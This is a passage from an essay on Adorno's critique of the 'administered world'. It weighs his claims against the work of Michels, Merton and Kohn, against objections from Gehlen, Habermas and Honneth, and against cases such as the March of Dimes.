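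The same is true of his claim that people who know they may one day be objects of public assistance forbid themselves any thought of real freedom. One could as easily suppose that people who need not fear hunger have more courage to contradict their employers.

### What individuals can still do

Many of Adorno's contemporaries hoped to make organizations more human, and he explained why he did not share that hope. The Nazis had hung colour prints and put flowerpots in offices and factories to suggest a community of the people. He thought American "human relations" programmes, with their psychological tests, were not so different in substance. Americans themselves joked about "cow sociology", after a dairy's advertisements in which the contentment of Elsie the cow was supposed to guarantee good milk. Adorno thought nobody could rescue the individual by watering him like a flower, though he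 said it would be stubbornly irrational to obstruct better working conditions.

Although he was speaking at a public conversation, Adorno was equally severe on the idea that people of good will could work out how to save man at a round table. He argued that conflicts of interest run throughout society, so it has no common subject that could carry out their decisions. He thought the only demand one could make without impudence was that powerless individuals remain in command of themselves by being conscious of their powerlessness. Reason, in his view, could "hibernate" better in an isolated person than in the more powerful groups that had given it up.

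Near the end of the lecture, Adorno said that there is too little organization in the material conditions of life and the relations that depend on them, and too much in private life, where people form their consciousness. He argued that resistance has to begin in private life and that it includes resistance to the culture industry, his and Horkheimer's name for the commercial production of films, broadcasts and magazines. Vaccinating people against its stupidity, he said, would already be a practice that changes society. He closed by saying that we may not know what man is or how human affairs should be arranged, but we do know what man should not be and which arrangements are false.

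This is more than the advice to despair that critics often find in Adorno, but it has a large gap. Isolated individuals cannot provide the additional organization that he wanted in economic life. He had faced this dilemma in the conversation with Kogon, but at Darmstadt he praised the lone thinker and left out the trade unions, parties and parliaments that would have to do the organizing.

### Michels, Merton and the polio foundation

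Two sociologists had already studied how means turn into ends, in much more detail than Adorno, who named neither of them in the lecture.

Robert Michels, a friend of Weber's, published his study of political parties in 1911. He drew largely on the German Social Democrats, whose party he had belonged to, and asked why organizations that fought for democracy were so undemocratic inside. A mass party cannot decide everything in meetings, so it appoints officials. They acquire skills the members lack, and they control the party's newspapers, funds and agenda. Many had been manual workers and would find it hard to go back. They have a good deal to lose if the state dissolves the party, so they avoid risks that might provoke the state. In this way, Michels wrote, organization turns from a means into an end.

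Michels described people with a reason to keep the organization going, whom Adorno's account leaves out. But he went too far in calling the result an iron law. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman showed in *Union Democracy* (1956) that the American printers' union had two lasting internal parties that regularly voted each other out of office. So the mechanism, though common, is not inevitable, and it depends partly on whether members can organize an opposition.

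In "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton described how a bureaucracy can lose sight of its purpose without any self-interest at the top. A bureaucracy works only if its officials apply the rules reliably, so it trains and rewards them for doing so. In time they come to value the rules for themselves and apply them even in cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization office held that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone there with an American expedition. Nobody in that office was trying to expand it or save it from closure, yet the rule had displaced the goal. Growth, self-preservation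 and loss of purpose therefore do not always occur together, although Adorno's quick sketch suggests that they do.

Neither Michels nor Merton dealt with an organization that achieves its purpose. Franklin D. Roosevelt, whose legs had been paralysed by an illness diagnosed as polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. Its March of Dimes campaigns collected small donations from millions of Americans, which paid for patient care and research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and the huge field trial of 1954. When researchers announced in April 1955 that the vaccine worked, the foundation had thousands of local chapters, experienced volunteers and a well-known name, but it would soon have very little polio to fight. In 1958 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that it would take up birth defects and arthritis. It later dropped arthritis, and as the March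 of Dimes it still works on the health of mothers and babies.

A follower of Adorno could use this case, because the foundation's leaders had an organization first and then looked for something to do with it. They also had the motives Michels described, since the staff would have lost their jobs if the foundation had closed. But the volunteers mattered too. David Sills, who interviewed many of them for *The Volunteers* (1957), found that they often saw the foundation as more than a polio charity and expected it to move on to another disease. In 1959 the foundation hired Virginia Apgar, the doctor who had devised the standard quick check of a newborn's condition, to run its work on birth defects, which could help children whether or not it also kept the foundation open.

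An organization that outlives its purpose has therefore not always failed. Adorno held that an organization's right to exist depends on what it serves, so by his own standard a new purpose could justify keeping it. A national network of volunteers takes years to build, and dissolving it may waste more than it saves. Whether such a body has become an end in itself depends on whether its leaders chose the new task because it needed doing or because it would keep donations coming, and on whether another group could have done more with the money. The Townsend movement, which the sociologist Sheldon Messinger described in 1955, does much worse by these tests. It had campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s and lost most of its support after Congress created Social Security. Its leaders then kept the remaining clubs going with social evenings and the sale of vitamin pills.

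## Later uses, objections and evidence, 1954 to 2026

At Darmstadt, Adorno had not explained why an organization that is only a tool should fight for its own survival. His "Culture and Administration" (1960), which began as a 1959 lecture, offers a reason. Organizations pursue their ends against other groups that want something else. An organization that stayed open to every wish of its members could not act, and the more firmly it holds together, the better its chances against its rivals. Its leaders therefore put cohesion before the members' interests, and in time before the original purpose. A trade union facing a united employers' federation may discipline members who strike without permission. The argument explains more about unions, parties and firms than about a land registry, whose only rivals are other offices that want the same money.

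### Culture and its administrators

Most of the essay is about a dilemma. An arts official has to apply general rules, but the value of a painting or a poem lies in what no general rule captures. Adorno quoted a remark by his friend, the pianist Eduard Steuermann, that the more people do for culture, the worse it gets. Yet artists whom nobody supports may lose their audience and their living. Adorno had no patience with people who tell artists to keep their distance from all institutions. He called the claim that good work will make its own way an edifying slogan, since nobody knows how much work has vanished.

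One of his examples is a brochure listing a summer's arts festivals across Europe so that tourists could plan their trips. He thought a festival should be a unique event, and that organizers who coordinate the dates destroy what is festive about it. This argument is not very convincing, since churches have published calendars of their feasts for centuries.

Adorno made a better case with the poet Paul Verlaine, a destitute alcoholic in his last years. Sympathetic doctors in Paris hospitals took him in and let him go on living as he had. Adorno thought that doctors in 1960 might be just as kind, but would have to answer to their administrations. Verlaine would become a welfare case, well fed and carefully treated, but cut off from the way of life that his poems came from. Adorno admitted that the administered world had in many ways become more humane, and was pointing to what was lost through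 that improvement. He did not say how many other destitute alcoholics in Verlaine's Paris had found no such doctors.

His practical advice was surprisingly moderate. He thought a city that buys paintings should rely on experts who understand painting, even if the voters dislike the choices, because such experts can protect art from the market and from popular resentment. He saw that this was circular, since it takes an expert to decide who the experts are, and he did not resolve the problem. But he thought that representative democracy, from which the experts derive their authority, allows "a certain balance". He also believed that individuals in a liberal democracy still have enough freedom inside institutions to help correct them a little. To those who expected everything from a total change of society, he replied that "excessive demand is a sublime form of sabotage". On the radio ten years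 earlier, he had not answered Kogon's appeal to democratic means, but he now accepted much of it.

### Rage against the weak

Adorno's later radio talk, *Education After Auschwitz* (1966), is much darker. In it he spoke of the "claustrophobia of humanity in the administered world". He argued that people feel shut in by a dense social net. The denser it becomes, the more they want to get out and the less they can, so they come to hate civilization. They turn this rage on people who seem both socially weak and, rightly or wrongly, happy. The constant pressure to conform also wears away the independence they would need to refuse a criminal order.

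Two facts that Adorno himself mentioned fit this explanation badly. He cited Kogon's observation that the tormentors at Buchenwald were mostly young farmers' sons, and concluded that civilization had made least progress in the countryside. But if a dense net produces the rage, it should be more common in cities. He also recalled the murder of well over a million Armenians during the First World War, in an Ottoman Empire that administered its subjects far less closely than Germany did. He traced genocide to aggressive nationalism, which can spread without an administered world. Claustrophobia may therefore contribute to persecution, but it cannot be a necessary condition.

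Adorno also returned to the "manipulative" character of *The Authoritarian Personality* and now gave Himmler, Höss and Eichmann as examples. People of this type have a "rage for organization" and care about getting things done but not about what they are doing. Adorno thought the type had become much more common, but his evidence was his own observation, some sociological studies he did not name, and newspaper reports about juvenile gangs.

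Adorno looked to education because he saw little chance of changing society in the near future. He wanted teachers to stop praising hardness, because people who learn to ignore their own pain also learn to ignore other people's. He proposed long-term psychoanalysis of the perpetrators, if they would cooperate, to find out how such people develop. He said the only real power against Auschwitz was autonomy, by which he meant the ability to reflect, decide for oneself and not join in.

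### Gehlen's defence of institutions

Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976), a conservative philosopher and sociologist who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, doubted that most people could bear so much autonomy. In his theory, human beings have weak instincts and no fixed environment, so having to decide everything afresh would overwhelm them. Institutions such as law, marriage and property relieve them of that burden. A couple who marry, for example, do not have to invent the rules of inheritance.

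Adorno and Gehlen (1965) argued about this in *Is sociology a science of man*, which a Berlin station broadcast on 3 February 1965. They agreed on much, including that there is no human nature prior to culture, and both made fun of solemn talk about "man". Adorno remarked that they had both written quite a lot about the symptoms of the administered world.

Adorno and Gehlen differed first about its cause. Adorno blamed market exchange, which reduces different things and kinds of work to a common measure, and he expected the differences to return if people produced for need instead. He did not blame technology, which he thought was probably good in itself. Gehlen asked whether individuals were more distinct in Russia or China, where buying and selling mattered less. Adorno said of course not, and called those societies a mockery of the idea of a liberated one. That may be a fair judgement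 of them, but if societies with much less market exchange level people just as thoroughly, market exchange cannot be the only cause. Pollock would have had less trouble with Gehlen's question, because he had put political power before profit in the dispute over state capitalism.

Gehlen then defended institutions. He said they limit freedom but also protect people from themselves and restrain a human tendency to fall apart. His generation had lived through four forms of government, three revolutions and two world wars, which had destroyed many institutions and left people inwardly insecure. He wanted to conserve what remained. He thought anyone who hoped to reform a university, for example, should first serve in it for a few decades and find out what was wrong with it.

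In reply, Adorno compared people to a child whose mother has turned it out into the cold and who then hides behind her skirts. He meant that institutions cause much of the distress that people ask them to relieve. He asked whether people could replace the present institutions with others that would relieve them less and leave them more room to become free, though he did not want to do without institutions altogether. He also doubted that people were as insecure as Gehlen claimed, since most of them kept all too exactly to the paths laid out for them. When Gehlen asked whether he would really burden everyone with fundamental questions, Adorno said yes, because he thought their happiness would otherwise be an illusion that would one day burst, with dreadful consequences. Gehlen accused him of making people dissatisfied with the little they still had.

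Gehlen had a point about what happens when institutions collapse, and a year later Adorno nearly conceded it. In *Education After Auschwitz*, Adorno connected fascism with the fall of the old imperial authorities, which gave Germans a freedom they were not ready for. He still rejected Gehlen's remedy, and for a good reason. People soon notice when someone recommends a tradition only to keep them in order, and a tradition they no longer believe in gives them little support.

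### Habermas on reason and law

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt, made the most influential objection from within critical theory. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he argued that Horkheimer and Adorno had noticed only that people use reason to control things and other people, and had missed that they also use it to reach agreement. If a neighbour asks me to turn my music down because her child is ill, I can question whether the child is ill, whether she has a right to ask, and whether she means what she says. If I accept her reasons, she has influenced me without controlling me.

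Habermas added in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985) that a critic who treats all reason as domination has nothing left to criticize it with, because criticism is itself reasoning. This objection is less damaging than it looks, since Horkheimer and Adorno wanted a better kind of enlightenment, not less reasoning. But they said very little about how people would reason together, and Habermas's theory explains this.

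Habermas kept part of the older diagnosis. Money and official power let strangers coordinate their actions without discussing them, and he thought a complex economy and a modern state could not work without them. He argued that the damage begins when money and power replace discussion in families, schools and public debate, which depend on it. He called this the colonization of the lifeworld. On this view, an administration is objectionable only when it takes over matters that people need to settle by talking.

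The difference is clearest in law. Constitutions bound rulers to rules, and democratic constitutions gave the ruled a part in making them. Welfare law then gave people claims against the state, but Habermas found that it secures freedom and takes it away at the same time. A disabled man, for example, can sue for his benefit and no longer depends on charity. But to pay him, the welfare office must fit his life into its categories, and it may send him to a counsellor who tells him how to live. Adorno had described this loss of freedom in his remarks on Verlaine, but he left out the right to sue.

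A defender of Adorno could reply that free discussion does not help much if society has already shaped what people want. Two employees may agree, without pressuring each other, that they ought to spend their evenings becoming more employable. Habermas has no quick way to tell whether such an agreement is their own. He also draws his boundary too sharply. As the American philosopher Nancy Fraser pointed out in 1985, families are places of unpaid work and male power as well as conversation. Even so, Habermas's account of law gives reformers something to act on, because a legislature can keep the benefit and drop the compulsory counselling.

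### Honneth's division between theory and observation

Axel Honneth, who later directed the Institute for Social Research, objected in *The Critique of Power* (1985) that Adorno modelled power over people on the mastery of nature. Unlike nature, workers and tenants argue with those with power over them and have their own ideas of what is fair, so any social order depends partly on what they will put up with. Adorno's theory takes hardly any account of this.

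In his preface to the 2011 French edition of Adorno's *Société : Intégration, Désintégration*, Honneth called the publication rather untimely. He wrote that capitalism had begun to reshape everyday life only around the time Adorno died, and that the book might take its readers back to the debates of the 1950s and 1960s. He found the general theory dogmatic in places, but thought the detailed observations of administration and markets were still useful.

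Adorno meant the man who manages himself like a personnel file as evidence of what society does to everyone, not as a character sketch, and he would probably have rejected praise for the portrait alone. Without the theory, the man is only someone Adorno once noticed. Still, one can keep the observation and treat the theory as a hypothesis, to be tested by studying the people whom administration should have affected most.

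### Testing the claim on employees

The American sociologist Melvin Kohn did this in "Bureaucratic Man" (1971), though he was not testing Adorno in particular. He used interviews from 1964 with a representative sample of 3,101 American men in civilian jobs. He rated how bureaucratic their workplaces were, mainly by the number of levels of supervision. To measure intellectual flexibility, the interviewers set the men small problems, such as giving the arguments for and against cigarette advertising on television. They also asked the men about their values and their attitude to change.

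Kohn found that men in bureaucratic organizations were somewhat more flexible, more open to new experience and more inclined to value self-direction, although he had expected bureaucracy to make them rigid. The differences were small but consistent. Education explained part of them, because bureaucracies hire better-educated men. Kohn attributed a larger part to more complex work, somewhat higher pay and, above all, much greater job security. Security seems to have made these men more independent, which counts against what Adorno had said at Darmstadt about people who expect to live on public assistance.

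A single survey cannot show whether complex work makes men flexible or flexible men find complex work, so Kohn and his colleague Carmi Schooler went back to 687 of the men in 1974 and found that both happen. Kohn (1976), in *Occupational structure and alienation*, examined what makes workers feel powerless or estranged from themselves. He found that a man's control over his own work mattered directly and his place in the hierarchy only indirectly. A man can lack that control in a small workshop as easily as in a ministry.

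Adorno's defenders can reasonably reply that he was describing a whole society. The self-employed grocer in Kohn's sample also filled in tax forms, depended on large suppliers and watched the same television as everyone else. Comparing him with a clerk is like testing whether a city's water is harmful by comparing people who drink it from different taps. Adorno had also said that the new type of person would be mobile and ready for anything, and such a person might do well on Kohn's problems. Kohn's study refutes the common belief that offices stunt the people who work in them, but it leaves open whether modern society stunts everybody.

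Repeated polls in West Germany come closer to answering that question. In 1951 the polling firm Emnid began asking people what children should learn above all. That year 28 per cent named independence and free will, and 25 per cent named obedience and submission. By the mid-1970s, after the state and the large firms had grown a great deal, about half chose independence and only about one in ten chose obedience. The polls recorded people's opinions, not their conduct, but the trend runs against Horkheimer's claim that people who submit to authority were becoming more common.

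Honneth has suggested how both the poll and Adorno could be right. In "Organized Self-Realization", an essay first published in German in 2002, he argued that the wish for an independent life, which spread in the 1960s and 1970s, had since become a demand on employees. Firms now expect them to show initiative and to present each job as something they have always wanted to do. This argument updates Adorno's idea of pseudo-individualization, and many job advertisements support it. But it also changes the claim, because Horkheimer had predicted more obedience. No fact could contradict a theory that counts both obedience and independence as signs of administration.

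### The concept today

Readers now come to Adorno mostly for other reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rise of nationalist and authoritarian politics has renewed interest in his social psychology and his work on antisemitism. His 1967 lecture on the new right-wing extremism became a bestseller in Germany when Suhrkamp published it separately in 2019.

The same lecture appears in a much larger collection of his talks from 1949 to 1968, edited by Michael Schwarz. Suhrkamp's *Posthumous Writings. Section V* lists the English, Chinese and Finnish translation rights as sold. An English volume contains ten of the lectures, including two from 1957 on the individual and present-day society. Schwarz's collection does not include the Darmstadt lecture. Its contents, as given in *Theodor W. Adorno NS*, a list of the posthumous writings, skip from 1951 to 1954, presumably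 because the 1953 text was already in the collected works.

Later writers have made more use of the idea that people who feel trapped turn on the weak than of the phrase "administered world". The sociologists Carolin Amlinger and Oliver Nachtwey take up a version of it in *Zerstörungslust* (2025), a study of the radical right in Germany that combines a survey with long interviews. They describe people who feel their lives are blocked and enjoy the thought of tearing things down. But they trace that feeling largely to a society that no longer provides the advancement it promised. A stalled career or an unaffordable house can make people feel blocked in this way even if the state administers them lightly.
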